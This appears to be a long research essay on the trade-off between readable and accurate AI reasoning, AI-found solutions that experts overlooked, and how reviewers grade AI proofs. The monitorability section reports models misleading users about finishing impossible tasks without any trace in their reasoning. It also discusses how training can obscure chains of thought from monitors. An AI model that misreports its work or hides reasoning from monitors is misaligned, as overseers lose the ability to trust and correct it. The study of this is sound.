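DeepSeek built R1 separately from R1-Zero, starting from the same base model, so the 19-point drop on AIME between the first two columns doesn't measure the effect of making R1-Zero readable. The version of R1 in the second column had been fine-tuned on only a few thousand examples and had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME and, by a wide margin, in programming, but it scored 9 points lower on CNMO and 4 lower on GPQA. Readability may account for some of that remaining gap, but DeepSeek also trained R1 to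 write well, follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and the table doesn't separate these effects.

### Switching between English and Chinese

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models mix languages because it helps them. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview, another Chinese reasoning model, on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. The model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to the Chinese versions, but in only 0.6% of its answers to the English versions.

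Some language switches had an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is more precise than its Chinese equivalents, and it takes one token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) instead of two. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". Sometimes it changed language completely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

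Li and colleagues then used software to block English words while the model worked on the Chinese problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. If blocking English made no difference, a gap this large would arise in only about two of every thousand experiments.

On fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance examination, blocking English improved accuracy instead. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had been trained on such problems mostly in Chinese and did worse when it habitually switched to English. They also trained a small program to predict from the model's internal activity whether switching languages would help. Using its predictions to guide switching raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

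The 5.6-point loss measures the effect of suddenly removing a habit that a model acquired in training. A model required to reason in one language from the start might have found other ways to do the same work. DeepSeek trained its 7-billion-parameter model under such a rule, and the model's mathematics scores hardly changed. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeek's experiment as evidence that mixing languages helps, but the only loss DeepSeek found was a slight one in coding.

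Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, came to the opposite conclusion about language mixing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which it had to work out, from characters' statements, who was a knight and always told the truth and who was a knave and always lied. Training raised the model's average accuracy on such puzzles from 19% to 89%. Answers that contained certain words from other languages generally scored lower than answers without them, so Xie and colleagues concluded that mixing hinders reasoning and recommended penalising it.

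Their evidence is weaker than that from blocking words, because they only compared the answers the model happened to write. A hard puzzle could cause both a wrong answer and a change of language. Li and colleagues found that their model switched languages more often in long answers, which tended to be for harder problems. The same analysis by Xie and colleagues shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Answers containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than answers containing "reevaluate", although the hyphen is very unlikely to have improved the reasoning.

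*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) extends the comparison to more languages by restricting the script a model may use. Requiring models to reason in the script of the question's language did not reduce accuracy for questions in English, French and Chinese. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, models were more accurate when they had to reason in Latin letters or Chinese characters, but this also made the reasoning harder to read for the person who asked.

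### Reasoning in the reader's own language

Someone who reads only Thai can't read a reasoning trace written in English. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six reasoning models in 11 languages. The models often ignored instructions to think in a particular language. One, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, almost always wrote in English when told to think in French. The researchers then wrote the first sentence of each trace themselves, in the requested language, saying that the model would think in that language.

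These are the average results for the same 32-billion-parameter model:

| Problems | Used the requested language: instruction only | Used the requested language: with opening sentence | Accuracy: instruction only | Accuracy: with opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
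| MGSM (grade-school mathematics) | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

The model lost a third of its accuracy on the competition problems and none on the easy ones. The other 32-billion-parameter model in the study also lost about a third of its accuracy on AIME, and the four smaller models lost between 44% and 52%. Fan's experiments with JSON forms showed a similar pattern, with the largest losses on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

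These losses probably reflect how little practice the models had, not a general conflict between readable and correct reasoning. Answers were usually more accurate when the models reasoned in English, even if the question was in another language, and English readers can follow that reasoning without any restriction on the model's language. Qi and colleagues trained a smaller model on 100 or 250 worked examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then kept to the language better, but its accuracy still suffered. That is very little training compared with the English and Chinese text such a model was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss further training could remove.

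### The dispute over illegible reasoning

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in their reasoning before giving a coherent final answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Illegibility increased with the difficulty of the question, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way.

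Jose also cut traces off at a legibility threshold and made the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggested that models were using text that people couldn't read, in which case forcing them to write legibly might make them much less accurate.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist challenged the findings about R1. Because R1 is free to download, many companies run copies of it for customers, and some set it up badly. A faulty copy can produce strings of unrelated words, in its final answers as well as its reasoning. Jose had noticed that R1 was more legible when run by some companies, but thought those companies were running compressed copies.

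Nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using R1 hosted by Novita instead of Targon, the company Jose had used. Both companies seem to have used the same kind of compression. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored each reasoning trace for illegibility.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
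| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The copy of R1 that wrote more legibly was also somewhat better at the task. With about 300 answers from each company, the difference in fully correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the difference in incorrect answers is harder to attribute to chance. The difference in incorrect answers was largest where the original reasoning had been worst. On questions where Jose's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

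Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and accepted that faulty copies had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jose added that the grader had sometimes given high illegibility scores to text that was merely hard to follow, and that it would have been better to check how well each company's copy performed before using it.

But Jose maintained that illegible text could still help a model, even if legible text would help it more. Nostalgebraist agreed with this distinction and explained that the rerun was meant to show only that the gibberish was no better than legible reasoning. In another of Jose's experiments, models answered each of 100 questions 100 times. Overall, legible traces were about as likely as illegible ones to lead to a correct answer, but on many individual questions one kind or the other did better.

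The 53% drop doesn't show whether readable reasoning lowers accuracy either. Cutting a trace short removes part of the reasoning, so accuracy might fall even if the whole trace were readable. The relevant comparison is with the same model reasoning at full length in readable text. For R1, the rerun comes close to that comparison and shows no sign that readability lowers accuracy.

Faulty copies don't explain every strange trace. Nostalgebraist describes the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as odd but readable at first, and much stranger later. Jose also thought the results for the Qwen models might depend less on the company running them, but wasn't confident.

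### Do more accurate models reason less clearly?

Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and how useful its reasoning is to weaker models, which might suggest that requiring readable reasoning makes a model less accurate. Their data cover 84,396 reasoning traces on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. But the paper's opening summary says that traces from the highest-performing models rank lowest, and its own table does not support this.

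| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |

The top two models in this table are from OpenAI, and both write short traces. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and usefulness is only about −0.17. Without the two OpenAI models, it is about +0.27. Neither figure means much with so few models, but the change shows how much the pattern depends on one developer's way of training.

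In these data, length matters more than accuracy to how useful a reasoning trace is. Longer traces tended to help weaker models more, with a correlation of 0.68, even though people often find long reasoning tiresome. One model that wrote about 5,700 tokens per trace ranked second for usefulness, while another that wrote about 700 ranked seventh. So requiring concise reasoning can conflict with requiring reasoning that others can use.

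Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether useful traces are easier to check. They had small models classify mathematics traces as right or wrong, and scored the results on a scale where 1 means catching every error with no false alarms. For errors the researchers had planted, the average scores were 0.93 on Kimi K2's traces, 0.90 on R1's and 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's. For errors those three models had made themselves, the scores were 0.80, 0.85 and 0.47. On science questions, the link between usefulness and ease of checking disappeared after the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small models lacked the necessary facts. The study didn't test human readers.

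How interpretable people find a reasoning trace may have little to do with how well it works as training data. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions using four kinds of traces: R1's original traces, summaries of them, explanations written after the fact, and program-generated traces guaranteed to be correct. Models trained on R1's original traces performed best, but 100 participants rated those traces the least interpretable of the four.

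This is evidence that a model can learn from reasoning that readers don't like. It doesn't show that making R1's traces clearer would have made them worse for training, because the four kinds of trace differed in more than clarity. For example, a summary leaves out steps, and an explanation written after the fact leaves out the false starts and checks that led to the answer. The participants also reported only their impressions of the traces, which may not match how well they understood them, as with Cantor's proof.

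### Paying with computation

An overseer may only need to find out whether a model cheated on a test or relied on a hint, which often doesn't require following every step of its trace. OpenAI defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to predict some property of a model's behaviour. Like legibility, monitorability depends on the reader. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a trace in French that contains everything the monitor needs but is useless to a monitor that doesn't know French.

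For most of their tests, they measure it as

monitorability = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 90% of cheating cases and clears 95% of honest cases scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that decides by coin toss scores 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. Odd grammar or stray words lower the score only if they hide information the monitor needs.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors generally did better when models reasoned for longer, and much better when monitors could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers. Developers can therefore make a model easier to monitor by having it reason for longer. For the experiments, the researchers trained models of different sizes, the largest with roughly a hundred times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. They then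 trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and varied how long each one reasoned.

A small model that reasoned for a long time could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. It was probably easier to monitor because a larger model does more calculation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can take place without appearing in the text.

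The small model needs more computation in total, and OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. As an invented example, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and one with 25 billion needs 12,000. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the small model uses 25 × 12,000 / (100 × 2,000) = 1.5 times as much, and the tax is 50%. Leike suggested measuring alignment taxes this way.

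OpenAI also uses the term for a small loss of capability. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer would get slightly better answers by letting the large model reason for longer than by switching to the small one. A developer who switches must therefore either use more computation to keep the same capability or accept slightly worse answers.

This tax differs from the legibility tax on final answers because nobody trained the models to write more clearly. The evidence for it is also limited, since OpenAI trained each model only once and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might look different on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI also didn't count the extra time that longer reasoning takes.

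Another way to use more computation is to question the model after it has answered. An overseer can ask whether it used a hint or did anything suspicious, and let the monitor read the reasoning behind its reply. This can't lower the accuracy of the original answer, which the model has already given. It improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, though the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

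Training for correct answers made the model's output unreadable in Kirchner's experiment, but it did not have that effect on OpenAI's newer models. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, it rose early and then stayed roughly level on average, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the second. They warn that longer training could still reduce it, particularly if developers reward short reasoning to save money.

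Training a model to reason briefly can remove information that a monitor needs, even if the model can do without it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a further stage of training that restored much of the lost monitorability. On three benchmarks, it also made behaviour easier to predict in models whose monitorability had not been reduced. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. Rewarding reasoning for its appearance, by contrast, can make it less informative, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that even training on outputs alone can have this effect.

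### Reasoning that models don't write down

All of these methods depend on models doing their reasoning in text. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how overseers could lose this and other ways of supervising AI. Guan and colleagues point out that larger models may rely less on written reasoning, and that future designs might not use it at all.

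Some simple misbehaviour already leaves no trace in a model's written reasoning. In one test, Guan and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because tools or essential information were missing. The models sometimes misled the user about whether they had done the task, with no sign of this in their reasoning. The researchers suggest that such a lie is too simple to need written reasoning.

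If models come to solve harder problems in this way too, requiring readable reasoning will probably reduce accuracy less, because restricting the trace has little effect on a model that hardly relies on it. But the trace will also be less useful to a reviewer. It could be clear and correct in every line and still leave out the steps that produced the answer, so the reviewer would have to check the answer in some other way.

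## Have AI systems found correct solutions that human taste passed over?

Even when taste has no effect on a model's training, it can make people miss correct answers by steering them away from the approach that works. Three recent results are possible examples. In each, an AI system found something that experts had missed: better designs for gravitational-wave detectors, a proof about whole numbers, and a counterexample to a famous conjecture. Taste may have played a part, but habit and the difficulty of the search explain the delays at least as well.

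### Detectors that looked like a mess

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space-time. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected one in 2015, sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Rana Adhikari, a physicist who had led the team that tuned the detectors, wanted to know whether a different layout would work better.

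Gravitational wave detectors have too many possible layouts to try one by one. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) estimates that ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million, each with its own distances and reflectivities to set. The paper instead starts from a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so changing a mirror's reflectivity can add it to the design or remove it. A layout can therefore be chosen by adjusting numbers, up to 187 for a three-by-three grid.

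Their search program, Urania, runs about 1,000 searches in parallel. Each one adjusts a design's parameters to improve its simulated sensitivity, then starts again from one of the better designs so far, with a little random noise added. The score penalizes designs that use more laser power than the parts could withstand, but it doesn't reward symmetry. The researchers had to calculate sensitivity at 100 different frequencies, because with fewer the program produced useless designs that worked only at the frequencies the program checked. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, they had 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors, even when they retuned Voyager for each task.

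In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari says the first outputs had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything" and were "just a mess". The team cleaned them up, but he says he would still have called the result ridiculous if a student had proposed it.

The design took months to understand. The program had added a three-kilometre ring where light circulates between the main instrument and the sensor that measures it. The ring helps because the pressure of laser light fluctuates and shakes the mirrors slightly, which hides slow signals. The same fluctuations also change the brightness of the outgoing light. The ring shifts each frequency by a different amount, so the two effects largely cancel in the measurement. Krenn and colleagues recognised this as close to a published scheme called variational readout. According to Quanta Magazine, Russian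 physicists had identified the principles decades earlier, but nobody had pursued them experimentally.

No one has built any of these designs, but in simulations they are roughly three to five times as sensitive as Voyager at the frequencies they target. A detector that can pick up sources four times as far away covers 64 times the volume of space, so gains of this size matter a great deal to astronomers. Adhikari thinks the existing observatory, LIGO, would have been only 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about these ideas.

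The main simulations include quantum noise and laser noise, but not the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings. When the researchers calculated this jitter for the simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities, so they lengthened those cavities. The all-purpose design still needs better coatings to deliver its full improvement at low frequencies.

Adhikari's remark about a student suggests that he might have rejected the design on sight, but no student had proposed it. The number of possible layouts is enough to explain why nobody had. Physicists knew the principle behind the ring but may have avoided using it because a long ring is expensive and small losses of light can spoil the cancellation.

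### A wrong turn at move one

The second case concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes form one, and so do 6, 10 and 15. The mathematician Paul Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(n log n) for every number n in it, using the natural logarithm. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that a primitive set's score can exceed 1 by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Lichtman, who worked on the problem for years, had proved a limit of about 1.40.

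This conjecture is number 1196 on a website that collects Erdős's problems. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

The proof depends on chains of numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain. If one picks a chain at random, the average number of members of the set on it is therefore at most 1. This average is also the sum, over every n in the set, of the probability that the chain passes through n:

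Σ P(chain passes through n) ≤ 1

So if someone can devise a random chain that passes through each large n with probability close to 1/(n log n), the left side nearly equals the set's score, and the conjecture follows.

A Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now, can generate chains like this. In the new proof, the process moves down from a number n by dividing it by q, which is a prime p or a power of p, with probability log p / log n. Here log p is the value at q of the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. The probabilities add up to 1 because the logarithms of n's prime factors, counted with repetition, add up to log n. For example, 12 has prime factors 2, 2 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

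Earlier work, going back to a 1935 paper by Erdős, had implicitly used a simpler rule that always divides by the largest prime factor.

| Step down from 12 | Divide by | Older rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 4 | 3 | 100% | 44% |
| To 6 | 2 | 0% | 28% |
| To 3 | 4 | 0% | 28% |

The last step of the proof is to reverse the process so that it starts at 1 and multiplies upwards. Under the older rule, the reversed chain reaches a large prime n with a probability of only about 0.56/(n log n), so this argument can't prove a limit below 1/0.56, or about 1.78. Lichtman needed further ideas to lower the limit to 1.40. Under the new rule, the probability is close to 1/(n log n) for every large n, which lowers the limit to 1.

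This is one of several versions in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao. The main proof of the conjecture takes about a page, given a few standard estimates. The same method gives a shorter proof of an earlier theorem by Lichtman and settles several other open conjectures. The company Math Inc. has checked a version of the main proof in Lean.

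In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Lichtman called the model's raw output "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. But he said the argument itself belonged in "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most perfect proofs.

Tao told the magazine that people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all begun with the same standard steps. In a forum comment quoted in heise online's *Creative solution*, he explained that people usually began by transferring the problem to a continuous setting, while the AI kept to whole numbers and used existing tools from discrete mathematics.

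There is some evidence that taste helped to form this apparent habit. Orzel reports a lecture in which the mathematician Nikhil Srivastava described two obvious ways to begin a problem that an AI had solved. One seemed more elegant because it allowed some clever tricks early on, but the successful proof took the plainer route. This account is second-hand, and Orzel forgot to write down the problem's number, though he was fairly certain it was 1196. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of aesthetics and convention. Neither account shows how much of the delay was due to taste, since a move that mathematicians first chose for its elegance can later become a habit.

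The effort of searching by hand is a weaker explanation here than it was for the detectors, because the formula was well known in neighbouring areas of mathematics and the argument is short. The solution doesn't seem to have been luck either, because the same model found a proof in eight of ten further attempts run by the company Arb Research.

### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map magnifies a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, one can undo the map near there. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, one can undo the whole map with another polynomial map.

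On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture is false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found the counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

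Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes some algebra, but the rest is arithmetic. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second point. Since three points end up in the same place, the map can't be undone. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day after the announcement.

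Finding such a map is much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao explains why brute force was unlikely to succeed. For a general map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant would all have to be zero (his post gives 1,299, apparently a slip), but the three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each. Even if each of those could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try.

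Tao's post explains the map using factorising. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). Three different pairs give this cubic, because any of its three factors could have been the linear polynomial, so the multiplication can't be undone in general. But suppose someone knows which factor was the linear polynomial, and the cubic then changes very slightly. Its roots also move only slightly, so it is still clear which one belongs to the linear polynomial, provided that the quadratic doesn't share that root. The multiplication can therefore be undone near each starting pair but not overall, which is the combination the conjecture ruled out.

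The pairs form a five-dimensional space and the cubics a four-dimensional one, so Tao adds conditions that reduce both to three dimensions. With the right conditions, polynomial formulas match the remaining pairs exactly with the points of ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but calls it a "miracle" and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Other mathematicians soon found more ways to understand the counterexample. David Speyer explained it in terms of the tangent lines of a curve, and Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) used the construction to produce counterexamples in every higher dimension. In September van den Essen, a specialist who had written a book on the conjecture, published a simpler derivation in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).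 This suggests that a person with the right starting idea could have found a counterexample by hand.

If taste was an obstacle here, it was probably because the conjecture's beauty made people less inclined to look for counterexamples, but nobody has shown that this happened. In the Quantum Calculus blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution*, a mathematician calls it a "beautiful conjecture" and regrets its loss. The more direct obstacle was the enormous number of maps, which people could have narrowed down only by thinking of a suitable structure.

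### Ugly texts, ugly ideas and unfamiliar ones

People can call a result ugly for at least three reasons. The text may be badly written, and someone can rewrite it and keep the idea. The idea itself may be ugly, like the long case analysis for the four-colour theorem, and remain so however well someone explains it. Or the idea may be unfamiliar, and seem better once people understand it.

An example from quantum optics shows that experts can mistake an unfamiliar idea for a bad one. Krenn's group used another program, PyTheus, to design a way of entangling two particles of light that have never interacted, so that measurements of the two are linked. The program's layout looked nothing like the standard 1993 design by Anton Zeilinger and colleagues, and Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". The new layout was simpler than Zeilinger's and used ideas from a separate area, the interference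 of several photons. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University built the experiment and confirmed in December 2024 that it worked.

| Result | How it first looked | The idea, once understood | Likeliest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector designs | Cluttered | Partly a known principle, partly still unexplained | Number of possible layouts |
| Entanglement experiment | Unrecognisable | Simpler than the standard design | Habit |
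| Erdős problem 1196 | Badly written | Short and elegant | Habit, perhaps encouraged by taste |
| Jacobian counterexample | An unexplained formula | Factorising cubics, plus one "miracle" | Number of possible maps |

The detectors are the most plausible example of ugly ideas, though it's too early to be sure. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from Krenn's institute, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the program's tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers. These tricks may come to seem elegant, as the ring did once the team recognised the principle behind it.

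At least some of the clutter in the detector designs was useful. Krenn and colleagues removed each part in turn, recalculated the sensitivity, and found they could discard most of the lasers without much loss. But they deliberately simplified one design, which targets the aftermath of neutron star collisions, further to get a layout they could explain, and this halved its sensitivity. Since volume depends on the cube of distance, a detector with half the sensitivity would observe about an eighth as much space. This directly measures the accuracy lost to simplicity, though only for one simulated design.

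### Elegance as a way to save effort

A preference for elegance can be sensible even if elegant ideas are no more likely to be right. A commenter on Orzel's post argued that people need a way to choose what to try, because working through an approach by hand takes a long time. Elegant approaches tend to be quicker to explore, and to abandon if they fail.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an elegant approach takes a week to test and succeeds 2% of the time, while a messy one takes ten weeks and succeeds 4% of the time. In 100 weeks, a mathematician could test 100 elegant approaches and expect two successes, or test ten messy ones and expect 0.4. Starting with the elegant ones is five times as productive, although each messy one is twice as likely to work. If a computer can test either kind in an hour, the messy approaches yield twice as many successes in the same time.

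This argument fits the detectors well, because a physicist could examine only a tiny fraction of the layouts. It fits problem 1196 less well, since the neglected approach was short. The argument also depends on people eventually moving on to the messy approaches. A field whose members share the same taste may instead keep trying variations on the elegant ones, even after those have stopped producing results. One remedy is to have a few people, or a program, start somewhere else, which doesn't require anyone to give up a preference for elegance.

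### Beauty in machine-designed experiments

In *The Future Won't Be Pretty*, the philosopher Michael Stuart goes further and argues that scientists should welcome ugly experiments. He counts an experimental design as beautiful if people take pleasure in it, and as good if it reliably identifies the effect of one thing on another. His main example is MELVIN, an earlier program by Krenn and colleagues, which found a way to produce a complicated entangled state after the researchers had tried for weeks without success.

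The physicist Aephraim Steinberg had called the resulting experiment "gorgeous". When Stuart questioned him, Steinberg attributed much of its appeal to the people who built it, and said the part the AI had designed was probably less elegant than many human designs. Stuart concludes that beauty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good experiment. He adds that a program is useful partly because it lacks human tastes, since a preference for pleasing designs would limit its search.

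His examples show that a good design can be ugly, but not how often this happens or whether beautiful designs are good more often than ugly ones. He also expects machine-designed experiments to be generally ugly, but PyTheus's simpler way of entangling particles is a counterexample. Some of the programs also simplify their designs, since both MELVIN and Urania include a step that removes unnecessary parts.

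Steinberg suggested another reason why these designs tend to look ugly. If a problem has an elegant solution, people will probably find it without help, so the problems left for machines are mostly those whose solutions are hard for people to think of. This selection would make AI solutions look messy even if most correct solutions were elegant. Problem 1196 is an exception, because people missed its elegant solution.

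Steinberg also warned Stuart against assuming that every complication in a machine's design is useful. Sometimes the program has rediscovered a known technique and added complications that do nothing. In other cases the complications seem to help. He had compared two light pulses for controlling atoms, a smooth one that his team designed and a jagged one from an optimisation program. The jagged pulse did better in simulations, and he didn't know why.

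Like the famous theories in physics, these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. Tao warned in his forum comments that people run AI models on Erdős problems thousands of times and mostly report the successes.

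## Do reviewers reject correct but messy AI work, or accept polished errors?

A reviewer may reject a correct AI answer because it is badly written (a false rejection) or accept an incorrect one, perhaps because it reads well (a false acceptance). In controlled experiments, people and models have given wrong answers more credit when the answers sounded confident or looked complete. There is much less evidence that experts reject correct AI work for its style. Mathematicians often complain about how AI proofs are written, but they seem to accept the correct ones anyway. Software maintainers reject many AI-written changes that pass their tests, often for good reasons.

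### Grading AI proofs like journal papers

The best evidence on experts comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems that the mathematicians have solved but not published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten questions in February 2026, with the answers kept encrypted for a short time. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, found one AI proof repellent but accepted it as correct. This batch had no formal grading, and some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

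*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that for the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three referees read each solution, which carried a random animal name in place of the system's name. The editors then gave each solution one of four journal-style verdicts. Of 39 solutions, they rated five essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. The first two verdicts counted as a pass.

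The organisers had told referees to give any comprehensible and correct solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations, so the batch is a poor test of how mathematicians would judge such work without that instruction. It can still show whether any of the 22 solutions that failed were correct but messy.

The editors' summaries describe none of the 22 as a complete and correct proof. Most proved the wrong statement, stopped short of the result or relied on a claim they didn't establish. The two closest cases are 8B and 10A (the number is the problem and the letter is the system). In 8B, the referees found "major gaps and/or incomprehensible explanations" in two steps, so they may have failed to follow a correct argument. One referee of 10A called its approach correct but said only a few experts could understand it as written, and another found specific pieces missing.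 Both solutions got "major revisions". The rule protected only comprehensible proofs, so a correct argument that nobody could follow might still have failed.

| Solution | Mathematics | Writing, according to the referees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1C | Correct | Best of the four for its problem | Minor revisions, for missing citations |
| 6C | Correct | "Not well written" | Essentially flawless |
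| 7B | Correct | Far too long, with a key term undefined | Minor revisions |
| 8C | Crucial step missing | Generally lucid and readable | Rejected |
| 10A | Right approach, with gaps | Clear only to a few experts | Major revisions |

Style did affect which passing grade a solution got, but not consistently. All four solutions to problem 7 were correct. The two that read most like a mathematician's work were rated essentially flawless, while the other two were judged to need minor revisions. But both solutions rated essentially flawless on problem 6 also drew complaints about their writing. One referee said 6B's arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that checking them line by line was quite difficult. Both referees of problem 1 thought solution 1A was correct, but only one asked for minor revisions, because some statements were hard to understand.

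The referees agreed that 7B would not meet publication standards although its arguments were correct. A journal without First Proof's rule might well have rejected it. That would be a false rejection if journals judged only whether a theorem is true, but they also have to judge whether a paper is fit for others to read. The solution used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and the referees guessed its meaning before judging the proof correct. Under another meaning, the proof might have been wrong. When exposition is unclear in this way, reviewers can't be sure which argument they are supposed to check.

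### Scoring correctness separately

First Proof changed its grading for its third batch, in October 2026. As First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains, about 30 experts reviewed the solutions double blind and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Incorrect proofs could lose marks because they waste readers' time, while a blank answer scored zero. A solution passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, which allowed for small, easily fixed errors.

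ProofCouncil, a program that calls several commercial models many times and checks their work, gave passing solutions to nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got a single attempt at each problem, gave passing solutions to seven. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Solvers to Research* that ProofCouncil got full marks for exposition on only four. First Proof (2026) adds in its announcement of the results that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

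These figures imply that some badly written proofs passed. A third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions, so at least three, had a negative score for exposition, and only one of the ten failed on correctness. At least two therefore passed on correctness despite a negative exposition score. Some proofs with inadequate citations also passed. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions passed, but referees judged the citations adequate in only four of the ten, so at least three of those that passed had inadequate citations.

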